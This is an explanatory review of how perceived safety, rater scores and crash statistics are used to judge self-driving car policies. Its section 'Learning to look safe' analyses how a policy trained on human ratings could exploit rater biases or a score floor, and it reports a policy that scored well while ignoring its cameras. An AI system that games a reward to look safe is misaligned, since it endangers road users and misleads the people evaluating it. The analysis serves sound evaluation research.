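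An error of more than two points means PCAD predicts a typical observer's ratings much better than any particular person's. The researchers also stretched each participant's ratings to fill the scale, so the model predicts which events a person finds riskier, but not how frightened that person is. Participants in the obstacle experiment gave a number for how much steering the obstacle would need, which is close to what PCAD computes, so its good fit there is less surprising.

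### A learned model of the same judgment

PCAD handles one other vehicle at a time. Huang, Yang and Hu (2025), in *Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk*, trained a neural network for city streets, which have dozens of road users. Twenty licensed drivers watched 113 clips of real driving on three screens and held down a key from 1 (no risk) to 5 (high risk) as each clip played. At each moment, a formula assigned a risk value to each of up to 30 vehicles and 10 pedestrians. The value was higher for those that would soon come near the car, were in the driver's line of sight or had a lot of energy relative to the car. The network then turned one second of these values into a predicted rating.

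People often disagreed about the same moment, so Huang and colleagues used *semi-supervised* learning. They first trained the network on moments where enough raters agreed, then used it to label the others, kept the high-confidence labels, and repeated this five times. They report that accuracy rose from 67.79% to 87.91%, but the first figure covers all the test moments and the second covers only those where raters agreed. Just six of the moments of agreement were in the riskiest category, against 184 with no risk, and the researchers added synthetic examples to balance the categories. The 75% success rate for the riskiest category, which a developer would most want to predict, is therefore based on six real moments.

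Nobody has run the two models on the same data, so their scores don't show which is better. When Huang and colleagues gave the same network inverse TTC in place of their own formula, it got 65% right on the easier test. This supports the idea in PCAD that people respond to more than the time until impact. The network can process a whole street, but every term in PCAD has a physical meaning, so a developer will learn more from PCAD about why a moment scored badly. *Research on a Driver's Perceived Risk Prediction Model Considering Traffic Scene Interaction* (2025) deals with disagreement differently, by also giving its network the driver's personal characteristics.

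### A brief scare and a long worry

A single rating doesn't show how perceived risk changed over time. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates this change for 105 scripted motorway events. The researchers showed clips of the events to 2,164 people online, who rated the most dangerous moment in each clip. They used the 141,628 ratings to reconstruct a curve of perceived risk for each event, assuming that perceived risk rises quickly after a manoeuvre begins and fades more slowly. People in a simulator had shown this pattern when they rated risk continuously.

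Clips with the same peak risk rating could differ considerably in total risk, because the risk spiked briefly in some and lasted in others. The network the researchers trained to predict the risk curves relied more on signs of conflict with another vehicle while risk was rising, and more on signs of stable motion while it was falling. People may not weigh these signs in the same way.

The shape of the curves depends on the continuous simulator ratings, which can be misleading. He, Happee and Wang collected such ratings in the merging experiment but did not use the timing, because participants pressed the sensor in a fixed pattern regardless of what the car was doing. He, Li and colleagues tested their method on nine simulator events they had held back, and the reconstructed curves were off by only 0.29 points on a 0–10 scale. All nine were merging events, so the test covered only one of the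 four event types in the online study.

### The same gap from in front and behind

Del Re and Olaverri-Monreal studied perceived safety through drivers' behaviour on real roads, assuming that drivers change lanes only when it feels safe. They took 1,546 lane changes from drone recordings of German motorways, each made just after one car had overtaken another with no other traffic close by. Either the slower car pulled out behind the car that had passed it, or the faster car pulled in ahead of the car it had passed.

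| Average at the start of the lane change | Slower car pulls out behind | Faster car pulls in ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between cars | 10.7 m | 17.3 m |
| Headway | 0.375 s | 0.616 s |
| Distance left if both brake to a stop | 30.8 m | 50.3 m |

Drivers accepted a much smaller gap to a car in front than to a car behind, although the speeds were similar. Both average headways are well below one second, which counts as dangerous, but the leading car was always faster, so the gap was opening and TTC did not apply. The last row, which allows the follower one second to react, also suggests that the typical lane change was safe. These real-road data show the same disagreement as the car-following example, but here headway is the measure that gives a false alarm.

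The researchers mention that side mirrors distort distance, though not by enough to explain the whole difference. Drivers may also accept a smaller gap when they are the driver behind, because they control it. The study doesn't show whether this is true, because the researchers didn't ask the drivers any questions, and some may have pulled out even though the gap felt tight. The results still give developers a reason not to program one "comfortable" distance for every manoeuvre. They don't show what a passenger would accept, since a passenger controls neither gap.

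### Driving style

Formulas about gaps leave out the manner of driving, which Oliveira, Proctor and colleagues (2019) tested in *Driving Style* using real driverless pods. The pods had no steering wheel or pedals and ran in an indoor arena laid out like a town centre. Twenty-two people rode in pods that behaved like a cautious human, slowing at every junction and creeping forward as if to look. Another 21 rode in "machine-like" pods that seemed to have the other pod's location. These drove straight through junctions when the way was clear and stopped for a pod that the passenger could not yet see. Each person took four rides of about four minutes and filled in Jian and colleagues' trust questionnaire after each.

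Average trust was slightly higher for the machine-like style on every ride, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). With so few people, the experiment had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference that small, so style may still affect trust. Trust, scored from 12 to 84, rose in both groups, from 59 to 67 for the human-like pods and from 63 to 69 for the machine-like ones.

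The interviews help to explain why neither style did better. Some passengers found the creeping reassuring because they would do the same, while others thought it odd that a machine with sensors all round needed to edge out. Several who rode in the machine-like pods could not work out why the pods had stopped for no visible reason. People in both groups disliked sharp turns. Both pods followed a script, so neither was actually checking for traffic or communicating. Passengers trusted the pods more after four uneventful rides, which gave them almost no information about how well the pods could handle traffic.

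More recent work links people's safety ratings to how smoothly the car drove. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 drivers in a simulator shared the steering with an automated car as it overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. On every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit the rider if the driver had not stepped in. Drivers felt less safe on drives with more *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes (slope −0.22), and safer on drives where the car spent longer in the oncoming lane (slope 0.22).

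Longer overtakes may have felt safer, despite the extra time facing oncoming traffic, because they were gentler and did not cut in early. George and colleagues warn that this result may apply only to their scenario. They report no link between feeling safe and how close the car came to hitting the motorcyclist. These results are exploratory and come from many comparisons with no correction for chance findings, so they are hypotheses to test. Participants could also see jerky motion through the headset but not feel it. Drivers who wrenched the wheel to avoid hitting the motorcyclist added jerk themselves, so jerk may partly be a sign of a drive that had already gone wrong.

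### Whether the car does what the driver wants

Owners who supervise a car every day judge it against what they would have done. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) analysed interviews with 99 people who used a test version of Tesla's supervised system. The researchers searched the transcripts for remarks about accelerating, braking, changing lane or keeping in lane that also mentioned safety or trust, then judged whether the car had acted on the driver's reasons, for example by braking when the driver thought it should.

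| Remarks about the car's driving | Car acted on the driver's reasons | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Driver felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Driver felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |

Every remark about feeling unsafe involved a car that did something the driver did not want, such as braking for no clear reason or merging too slowly. In the 13 remarks in the top right, drivers felt safe even though the car did something they did not want. Some decided that the car had made the better choice, as when it moved into a lane that turned out to be faster. Others felt safe because they could easily overrule the car. One said, "I keep my foot almost always on the gas pedal".

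That driver felt safe because he or she was ready to intervene, so the feeling is not evidence about the car. A robotaxi passenger, who has no pedal, would lose that sense of safety. The counts also come from volunteers whom the researchers found through social media. Drivers often described their feelings and the car's behavior in the same remark, so those who felt unsafe may have been more inclined to say the car did something wrong. The interviews took place before Tesla switched to a single network, so they are better evidence of how supervising drivers form judgments than of what owners think of the current policy.

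### The view from the crosswalk

Pedestrians have even less information to judge by. Oliveira and colleagues cite a study by Dey and Terken, who watched hundreds of encounters between pedestrians and ordinary cars and found that pedestrians and drivers rarely signalled to each other, and that pedestrians relied mostly on how the car moved. If pedestrians judged safety by motion alone, a self-driving car that moved exactly like a human-driven one would seem equally safe to them.

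*Perceived Safety and Comfort of Pedestrian Interactions with Self-driving Vehicles* (Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues, 2023), a University of British Columbia study, tested whether people judge a car's driving differently when they believe it is self-driving. In late 2021, 1,133 residents of the province watched the same eight clips of cars meeting pedestrians at crosswalks without signals. People were driving all the cars, but the researchers labelled a random half of the clips as self-driving for each viewer, and 96% of viewers believed it. Viewers rated how well the car yielded, how comfortable the pedestrian felt and the risk of injury.

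Labelling a car as self-driving was enough on its own to raise some people's ratings and lower others'. Gill and colleagues measured each person's bias in seconds of *passing time*, the interval between one road user leaving the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it. For comfort, 41% of people had a bias of at least one second against self-driving cars, 34% had a bias of at least one second in their favour, and 25% fell in between. A self-driving car would have to leave 3.7 seconds more than a human driver for 85% of people to feel as comfortable with it.

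The average bias against self-driving cars was small but statistically clear. The individual figures are less reliable, because each person rated only four clips of each kind, and only 13.5% had a comfort bias that the researchers could distinguish from zero. Some people therefore probably appeared sceptical or enthusiastic by chance. The 3.7-second figure is also a long extrapolation, since passing times in the clips were four seconds at most. The viewers also had to guess a stranger's comfort from video. Even so, the experiment shows that two people can watch identical driving and disagree about its safety because of what they believe is driving.

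### What a ride cannot show

Passengers can observe a car's gaps, closing speeds, jerk and approach to junctions on every trip, but almost no trips include a rare failure. For example, if a policy overlooks motorcyclists in low sun and this causes a dangerous moment once in 50,000 trips, a passenger who takes 500 trips has about a 1% chance of experiencing one.

A developer who makes this policy brake more gently and leave wider gaps will improve all 500 trips, and ratings will probably rise. The wider gaps also make the car somewhat safer, because they leave time to recover from mistakes. But the car will still overlook the motorcyclists. If the developer fixes only that fault, the policy will be safer, but hardly any passengers will notice. PCAD would give similar results, because it is calculated from the car's motion at each moment and has no term for how often the policy fails. He, Happee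 and Wang cite earlier research that drivers cannot keep track of the odds of infrequent events as support for basing a model on difficulty instead of probability.

Judging a car by its smoothness can penalize good driving. Braking hard for a child who runs into the road produces as much jerk as braking hard for a shadow, and a passenger looking at a phone feels the same jolt either way. Developers who train a policy on ratings of smoothness have to keep it from learning to avoid hard braking even when it is needed.

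## Using human ratings to score and train driving policies

Crashes are too rare to show quickly whether a change to a policy has improved its driving. Developers can instead ask people which of several ways of driving through a scene are good, then use the answers to score the policy and train it to score well. People usually rate a *trajectory*, which is a path with times attached, so their ratings cover the car's speed as well as where it goes.

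An older score, *average distance error*, measures how far a policy's trajectory lies from the one a human driver took, so it penalises good alternatives. If the human steered round a stopped bus, a policy that waits behind the bus scores badly, even if waiting was just as sensible. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposed Waymo's Rater Feedback Score to fix this by comparing the policy's trajectory with several that people have rated.

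### Three rated trajectories for one difficult moment

The score uses 4,021 recorded scenes that Waymo chose for being rare, such as a pedestrian falling off a scooter. In a sample of 6.4 million miles, software flagged 0.1% of the miles as unusual and human reviewers kept 30% of those, or about 0.03% of the total. (Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the page for its public challenge, gives 0.003%, which doesn't fit these figures.)

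Raters first choose the *critical moment* in each scene. They watch the whole clip, decide what the car should do, and look for the earliest frame in which the problem is visible. They are instructed to pick a frame where the recorded car has already begun to respond, for instance by braking. A policy under test receives the car's motion up to that moment, so it may get a hint of the right answer.

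A motion-prediction model then generates up to 64 trajectories for the next five seconds. Software groups them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and passes a varied sample, usually fewer than 12, to the raters. The raters select three. At least one must show good driving, and the others should be different and may be worse.

Each trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. The deductions add up, and raters may take off more when a trajectory has several faults. The best of the three trajectories always scores at least 6, which Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible trajectory.

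Under these rules, one safety fault lowers the score as much as unnecessary braking and hesitation combined. A trajectory that passes too close to a cyclist could score 8, the same as one that is only overcautious, unless the rater finds a second fault in it.

The raters also have information that no passenger has. Their software shows a map, marks all the road users and lets raters play the recording forward to see what everyone did next. This makes collisions easier to spot, but it may also lead raters to penalise caution too heavily. Slowing down for a child at the kerb can look unnecessary once the recording shows that the child stayed there. The recording can also mislead raters because other people might have acted differently if the car had. These expert ratings, made with hindsight, may therefore differ from how safe the same driving feels to a passenger.

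### From three ratings to a score for any trajectory

A policy will almost never reproduce a rated trajectory exactly, so the score allows some error. Each rated trajectory has a rectangular *trust region* around the car's position at three seconds and another at five seconds. The first extends 4 metres forwards and backwards and 1 metre to each side, and the second extends 7.2 metres and 1.8 metres. These distances apply in full when the rated trajectory starts at 11 metres per second or faster. They shrink linearly at lower starting speeds, down to half at 1.4 metres per second, and stay at half below that.

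A prediction inside the region gets the rated trajectory's full score, $s$. Outside it, the score decays:

$$s \times 0.1^{\,\max(d-1,\;0)}, \qquad d = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{long}}}{\tau_{\text{long}}}, \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the error along the road or sideways, and $\tau$ is the limit in that direction.

For example, a trajectory that raters scored 8 starts at 6.2 metres per second. The multiplier is 0.75, so at three seconds the limits are 3.0 metres along the road and 0.75 metres sideways. If a policy's prediction is 3.6 metres too far forward but within the sideways limit, its error is 1.2 times the limit, so it scores $8 \times 0.1^{0.2}$, or about 5.0. An error of 2.9 metres would have left the score at 8, and one of 3.9 metres would have halved it to 4.

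Xu and colleagues make this calculation for all three rated trajectories and keep the highest result. They then average the results for three and five seconds and raise any final score below 4 to 4. (Waymo's challenge page describes using the closest rated trajectory instead of the highest result.) If the prediction in the example were inside the trust region at five seconds, its overall score would be about 6.5.

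The formula accounts for distance from the rated trajectories but not for what is in the car's way. A car that ends up 2.9 metres too far forward still scores 8, whether those metres are empty road or a crosswalk with someone on it. The floor of 4 also limits how much a disaster can lower the score. A floor makes some sense, since a trajectory far from all three might be good driving that the raters didn't select. But a policy that turns right when every rated trajectory turns left gets a 4, and so does one that drives into a crowd, if no rated trajectory is nearby. If a policy otherwise scores 8, one such scene in 100 lowers its average by only 0.04.

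### Whether a higher score means better driving

Xu and colleagues checked the score by making changes to a simple policy that should improve its driving. The policy scored 7.14 at first, 7.22 after training on the rare scenes, 7.30 when it could use more than one camera, and 7.39 when it also sampled several answers for each scene. The score rose with each change, as expected, but this supports the score only if each change actually improved the driving.

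They also compared the rater score with average distance error for 19 systems that other teams submitted, and found only a mild correlation. One system had among the smallest distance errors but a lower rater score than most. So the two scores measure different things, but this comparison doesn't show which better reflects good driving.

The supplement to the paper's conference version, *WOD-E2E* (2026), reports a better test. Researchers made a simulated car follow the rated trajectories while other road users reacted to it, and recorded collisions, driving off the road, progress and other outcomes. The trajectory that raters scored highest also did best in the simulator 82% of the time. Choosing by average distance error identified the simulator's best trajectory 51% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among three.

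This is good evidence that raters can recognise a trajectory that works out well in simulation. It isn't fully independent, because the raters had already seen the recorded future of the same scene. The simulated car also followed the rated trajectories exactly, so the test didn't cover the trust regions, which turn three ratings into a score for a policy's own trajectory.

Neither the paper nor its supplement reports how closely two raters agree on the same trajectory, so readers cannot tell how much a policy's score depends on who rated the scenes. The simulator result makes it plausible that policies with higher scores crash less on real roads, but nobody has shown this.

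### The leaderboard, and a policy that ignored its cameras

Waymo (2025) ran a public challenge based on the score from 31 March to 22 May 2025. Its *Challenges* page announces no formal contest for 2026 but keeps the leaderboard open. The highest score in the table in *NTR* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is 8.0461, for the paper's own system. The figures below come from that paper and from *MTR-VP* (Keskar, Trivedi and Greer, 2025), and all are for Waymo's hidden test scenes.

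| System | Rater Feedback Score |
|---|---|
| NTR, two copies combined | 8.0461 |
| RAP, several models combined | 8.0430 |
| NTR, first copy | 7.9982 |
| Poutine | 7.9860 |
| NTR, second copy | 7.9445 |
| Waymo's baseline | 7.5281 |
| MTR-VP | 7.3433 |
| MTR-VP with blank images | 7.3409 |

The differences at the top are too small to support a ranking. The two copies of NTR have the same design and differ only in the random seed used in training, yet their scores are 0.054 apart. NTR's lead over RAP is 0.003. In a plain average over the 1,505 test scenes, a single scene that went from 8 to 4 would cost about that much. (The leaderboard averages over 11 types of scene, so the exact cost depends on the type.)

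Poutine's developers used the Rater Feedback Score as the reward in reinforcement learning. AutoVLA, a similar system rewarded for keeping distance error small, scored 7.556. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap between the two systems' scores mainly to the reward. They may be right, but the systems also differed in their training data and in how they wrote out their reasoning before choosing a trajectory. Waymo has released ratings for only 479 scenes, so a reward based on them uses at most 1,437 rated trajectories. Training a policy to raise a score will usually raise the score, whether or not the policy becomes safer.

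The bottom two rows of the table are more worrying. Keskar and colleagues built a policy that takes in images from three cameras, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight. When they replaced the images with blank ones, the score fell by 0.0024. In scenes involving pedestrians, the policy scored 7.51 with or without the real images, compared with 7.67 for Waymo's baseline. The policy had learned to continue the car's recent motion and effectively ignored the cameras.

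A car that cannot see pedestrians scores only 0.19 below the baseline, even though it is obviously unfit for the road. The choice of critical moment may partly explain the small difference. If the recorded car has already begun to brake at that moment, a policy that simply continues its motion will brake too. Keskar and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they warn that ratings don't fully capture safety and that three trajectories cannot represent every reasonable choice.

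All of these scores are also *open-loop*, meaning that the policy proposes one trajectory from a recording and its choice doesn't affect what happens next. Li and colleagues also put their system in a real vehicle, but acknowledge that its safety in rare situations, when its decisions do affect what happens next, "remains to be established".

### Models that stand in for raters

Human raters are expensive, so developers often score trajectories with fixed rules, such as the widely used Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS). EPDMS takes a weighted average of scores for time to collision, progress, lane keeping and comfort, then multiplies it by penalties for faults such as collisions and running red lights. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied EPDMS to expert human driving, which scored 0.90 out of 1. Lane keeping was one of the weak points. A driver who stays more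 than half a metre from the centre of the lane for over two seconds gets zero for lane keeping, even when steering round a stopped truck.

Song and colleagues trained a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to choose the better of two trajectories in such cases. One trajectory in each pair was the path the human drove. The model's choice matched the human label in 76% of 1,166 test pairs.

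Always choosing the human-driven path would have scored higher than that. The paper's main author alone labelled all the test pairs, and preferred the human's path in 912 of them, or 78%. The model wasn't told which path was the human's, so it couldn't simply follow that rule, but much of its success may come from recognising human-looking paths. The training labels were even weaker than the test labels, because the researchers assumed that the human's path was better for one type of pair and used labels from GPT-5 for the other.

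DriveJudge, from Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, gives the vision-language model a narrower job. The model looks at the scene and marks each of seven rules as useful or questionable there. Ordinary code then calculates a score $s_m$ for each rule from the positions of the car and other road users, and DriveJudge averages the scores of the rules that apply:

$$S = \frac{\sum_m g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_m g_m w_m}.$$

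The gate $g_m$ is 1 for a useful rule and 0 for a questionable one, and $w_m$ is the rule's weight. Suppose a car crosses the centre line to pass a stopped truck, and scores 0.9 for progress and 0 for lane keeping. With equal weights, the average is 0.45. If the model marks lane keeping as questionable, the score becomes 0.9.

Sun and colleagues built a training set from 33,577 two-second samples of human driving that had scored badly on at least one rule. People judged whether the driving in each sample was reasonable in context, and 15.3% of the samples failed. When people approved of driving that a rule had scored low, the training label marked that rule as questionable.

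On 1,083 test samples, DriveJudge scored a reasonable sample higher than a failure about 79% of the time, compared with 58% for EPDMS and 49% for GPT-5.4 when it was prompted to score the driving directly. Guessing would give 50% on this measure, which is the area under the curve (AUC). These results strongly support combining a model's interpretation of the scene with exact measurements.

DriveJudge also matched 83% of the preferences in DriveCritic's test set, compared with 76% for DriveCritic itself, but only after Sun and colleagues had removed 304 of the 1,166 pairs as too ambiguous. Song and colleagues had already discarded the pairs they found ambiguous, so the two teams disagreed about whether about a quarter of the remaining pairs showed a clear preference. This is indirect evidence that raters disagree often enough for the lack of an agreement figure from Waymo to matter.

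DriveJudge has risks that these tests don't address. The driving failures it covers are human ones, such as cutting a corner or running a red light, and a learned policy may fail in ways that no human driver does. The model can also switch off a rule that should apply. Under its instructions, the collision rules are always critical when other road users or obstacles are visible, but the formula doesn't enforce this. If the model marks the collision rule as questionable, the penalty for a collision disappears. Sun and colleagues tested DriveJudge only on recordings and left its use as a training reward to future work.

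### Letting pedestrians adjust the reward

Non-experts can judge a policy. In an experiment at the University of Warwick, 124 students used a keyboard to control a pedestrian crossing a road in a simple two-dimensional game, while a learned policy drove a car towards the pedestrian. After each crossing, the students rated the safety of the car's speed, position and steering from −3 to 3.

The policy's reward had terms for going fast, being close to the destination and keeping a steady heading. Each term had five possible slopes, and a student's rating changed the slope of the matching term. The researchers had trained a policy for each of the 125 combinations in advance, so the next car a student met could reflect that student's latest ratings.

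The median rating for position and steering rose from −1.33 to −0.66 over the first ten crossings. Ratings for speed, which had started near zero, did not improve. The researchers reset the policy after each round of ten crossings, and ratings improved significantly in the first two rounds but not in the last three. Cars that a person was secretly steering had a median rating of 1.67, compared with −0.67 for the learned policies. The researchers had deliberately left those policies partly trained.

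Ratings can therefore make a poor policy seem somewhat less unsafe. Some of the improvement may come from students getting used to the game, since the study had no comparison group whose ratings left the policy unchanged. The reward also had no term for how much room the car gave the pedestrian, so the ratings could only change the car's pace, directness and steadiness. The students' safety ratings showed no relation to how confidently they crossed.

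Hitting the pedestrian ended the run with a very large penalty that no rating could change. This feature is worth copying because it let the students' opinions affect the car's driving style without making a collision any more acceptable.

### What labellers believe about the car

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's preferences supply the reward. A rater who compares two trajectories may also be thinking about what the particular car can handle. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short road along a cliff edge and a longer one inland. The short road is better for a car that steers perfectly. If a rater prefers the short road but the trained car steers imperfectly, the car may go over the edge.

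Their model of how labellers choose can be written as

$$P(1 \text{ preferred to } 2) = \frac{e^{\alpha G_1}}{e^{\alpha G_1} + e^{\alpha G_2}}.$$

$G_1$ and $G_2$ are the values the labeller sees in the two trajectories, and a larger $\alpha$ means more consistent choices. Dandekar and colleagues propose that labellers judge each action as if the car will afterwards drive as well as they *believe* it can, whereas a common assumption is that they judge it as if the car will drive perfectly.

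Suppose a risky overtake is worth 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, while waiting is worth 0. A labeller who believes the car succeeds 90% of the time values the overtake at 0.8 and prefers it to waiting. If the car really succeeds 30% of the time, the overtake is worth −0.4, and training on the labeller's preference teaches the car to attempt a manoeuvre it usually fails at.

The researchers used a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares to test the effect of wrong beliefs about an agent. They simulated labellers who assumed that some share of the agent's moves would be random, and varied the true share separately. When the agent made no random moves, labels from labellers who correctly assumed this led to an average return of 7.92, while labels from those who assumed half its moves were random led to 3.47. When half the moves really were random, the accurate belief again led to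 a higher return, at −7.36 against −8.45. But when 10% of the moves were random, the return was highest when labellers assumed that none were.

Next, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people online to test whether people's beliefs affect their labels. Some first watched a simulated car obey the law and overtake safely, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. All the driving in these clips was legal.

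People who had seen the crashes preferred caution more strongly than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31, where 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap between the groups. Neither group differed significantly from people who had watched no video.

The result probably reflects a real effect, but its size is uncertain. The researchers excluded 113 people who failed quality checks, then balanced the groups at 46 each. They also analysed only the answers people gave with extremely high confidence. If the videos changed how confident people felt, that choice could have exaggerated or hidden some of the difference. The finding fits the Canadian crosswalk experiment, in which labelling a car as self-driving changed some people's ratings of identical driving.

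Preference labels can go out of date. Training on preferences collected when a policy was clumsy may make its successor too timid. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers clips of the current policy's driving before asking for their preferences. They warn that the clips must be representative, because a developer could use the same method to hide failures and steer the labels.

### Learning to look safe

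Ratings reflect both the quality of the driving and the raters' errors. A policy trained to maximise ratings learns whatever raises them, including behaviour that raters wrongly favour. Suppose raters give smooth trajectories 2 points too many. A smooth trajectory that deserves a 6 then gets an 8 and beats a rougher one correctly rated 7. This does little harm if the policy can produce only a few kinds of trajectory. The more kinds it tries during training, the more likely it is to find ones that raters overrate.

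The weaknesses a policy could exploit depend on who rates it and how. Passengers' ratings could discourage even necessary hard braking, but Waymo's raters can see the hazard and are less likely to penalise the braking. The Rater Feedback Score's weak points are more likely to be the size of its trust regions and its floor. Suppose a policy can choose a cautious trajectory that is certain to score 6, or a bold one with a 60% chance of scoring 8 and a 40% chance of hitting someone. Because the floor gives the collision a score of 4, the bold choice averages 6.4 and training favours it. If a collision scored 0, the bold choice would average 4.8 and training would favour the cautious one.

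These are inferences from how the scores work. None of the studies described here found a driving policy that had learned to look safe at the expense of being safe. The closest case is the policy that ignored its cameras, but its developers trained it to copy recorded driving, not to please raters. It shows that a rating-based score can miss a dangerous defect, but not that training on ratings creates one. The same concern applies to using a perceived-risk formula such as PCAD as a reward, or tuning a dashboard display to raise trust, and it needs separate testing in each case.

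A direct test would train two copies of one policy, one with ratings as the reward and the other with a reward based on simulated collisions and near misses. People who didn't know which was which would rate both, and researchers would count the collisions each caused in a simulator where other road users react. If the copy trained on ratings got higher ratings but caused more collisions, it would have learned to look safe without driving more safely. The comparison between Poutine and AutoVLA cannot settle this, because the systems differed in several ways and the published scores don't include collision counts.

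Until someone runs such a test, developers have good reason to follow the Warwick design and keep the collision penalty separate from the ratings, so that pleasant driving can never offset a collision.

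## How actual safety is established and why watching cannot establish it

Checking whether a policy that people rate highly also crashes less requires its fleet's crash rate, which is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. It also requires a rate for human drivers that covers the same kinds of crash on the same kinds of road, which is harder to find.

### A fair human benchmark

Driverless fleets report far more of their crashes than people do. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires operators to report crashes under its Standing General Order. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the order covered even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, until a 2025 amendment raised the damage threshold. Human drivers generally have to report only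 crashes that cause injuries or more than about $1,000 in damage, and about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Comparing raw crash counts therefore makes driverless cars look worse than they are.

Researchers can limit the comparison to more serious crashes, correct the human figures, or do both. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are not reported to the police. The corrected human rate is 3.77 per million miles and Waymo's is 0.67, which is 82% lower. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so the correction accounts for only a small part of the difference.

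Both rates also have to count the same thing. Suppose two human drivers each go 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A robotaxi that goes 100 miles and then crashes with someone else's car also has one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. An analyst who counts crashes for the humans and crashed vehicles for the robotaxi will wrongly conclude that the robotaxi is twice as dangerous.

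Human crash rates also vary widely by location. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. To calculate these benchmarks, Waymo uses crash and mileage records from the counties it serves, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It cannot adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

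The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo says it includes them because it wants to measure how its cars affect current traffic, which is what a regulator needs to know. But for a sober, attentive person choosing between driving and taking a robotaxi, the average driver is too easy a standard. Nobody has good figures for how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated in the same way.

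### How many miles are enough

If crashes happen independently at a rate of $r$ per mile, the chance of having none in $n$ miles is $e^{-rn}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-rn} = 0.05, \qquad r = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a fleet drives a million miles without a crash, we can conclude only that its crash rate is probably below three per million miles. Showing that a fleet's death rate is below one per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the required total rises to about 474 million miles.

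In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock used this argument to show that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before release. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the argument requires 275 million miles of driving, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reported. Estimating a car's death rate to within 20% of the true figure takes much more driving, because it requires observing about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles.

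In 2016, Paddock told GlobalSpec that the most any developer had logged was about 1.3 million autonomous miles. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and it now adds more than 4 million a week. But it drove most of those miles while carrying the public, so its record doesn't refute the argument that proving safety by driving is impractical *before* release.

Even 271.3 million miles is barely enough to draw conclusions about deaths. At the 2015 national rate of 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles, cited in RAND testimony, human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would still have about a 5% chance of having none. Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate because it hasn't driven enough miles. Injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths in the RAND figures, so a fleet can show a difference in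 injuries much sooner.

### What one rider can learn

A person who rides ten miles a day covers 3,650 miles a year. If the system crashes once per million miles, the rider's chance of being in a crash that year is $1 - e^{-0.00365}$, or about 0.4%. If the system crashes ten times as often, the chance is 3.6%, so about 96% of its riders still go the year without a crash.

A clean year is therefore almost no evidence about which system the rider is using. A rider who first thought the two equally likely should now see a 51% chance that it is the safer one. Reaching 95% would take about 90 clean years.

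A crash is much stronger evidence. After one, the same rider should put the chance of being in the worse system at about 91%. But if a million people ride in the safer system, roughly 3,600 of them will be in a crash each year and will have good reason to suspect they are in the worse one.

Pooling the riders' experience shows which system is safer, although almost none of the riders could tell from their own rides. A thousand people riding for a year cover 3.65 million miles, in which the safer system would have about four crashes and the worse one about 37.

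Riders also see mistakes that don't lead to crashes, and these happen more often than crashes do. A passenger whose car runs a red light has learned something important, but cannot tell how often such mistakes lead to harm.

### What simulation adds

Engineers can use a simulator to test a policy in thousands of dangerous situations without waiting for them to happen on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and ran its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second figure is more informative, because not speeding or driving drunk is enough to avoid starting many fatal crashes.

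However, reconstructed crashes all come from human driving, so they cannot include a crash that only a learned policy would cause, such as one that results from mistaking a shadow for an obstacle. The results also depend on whether the simulated road users behave like real ones.

Another approach is to split a rare event into steps that happen often enough to measure. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models a car as fast or slow, at an intersection or between intersections, and braking for a hazard or not. When a hazard appears, the car may detect it in time, detect it late or overlook it. Some overlooked hazards end in an accident, and others go away by themselves. The model takes the rate of hazards from recordings of human driving and the chance of overlooking one from perception tests.

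A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this helps. If ten hazards appear per hour, the car overlooks one in 100,000, and a tenth of the overlooked hazards lead to an accident, the car has one accident per 100,000 hours. Popov and colleagues give that rate as the limit for matching an average German driver. Confirming it by driving alone would take about 300,000 hours without an accident.

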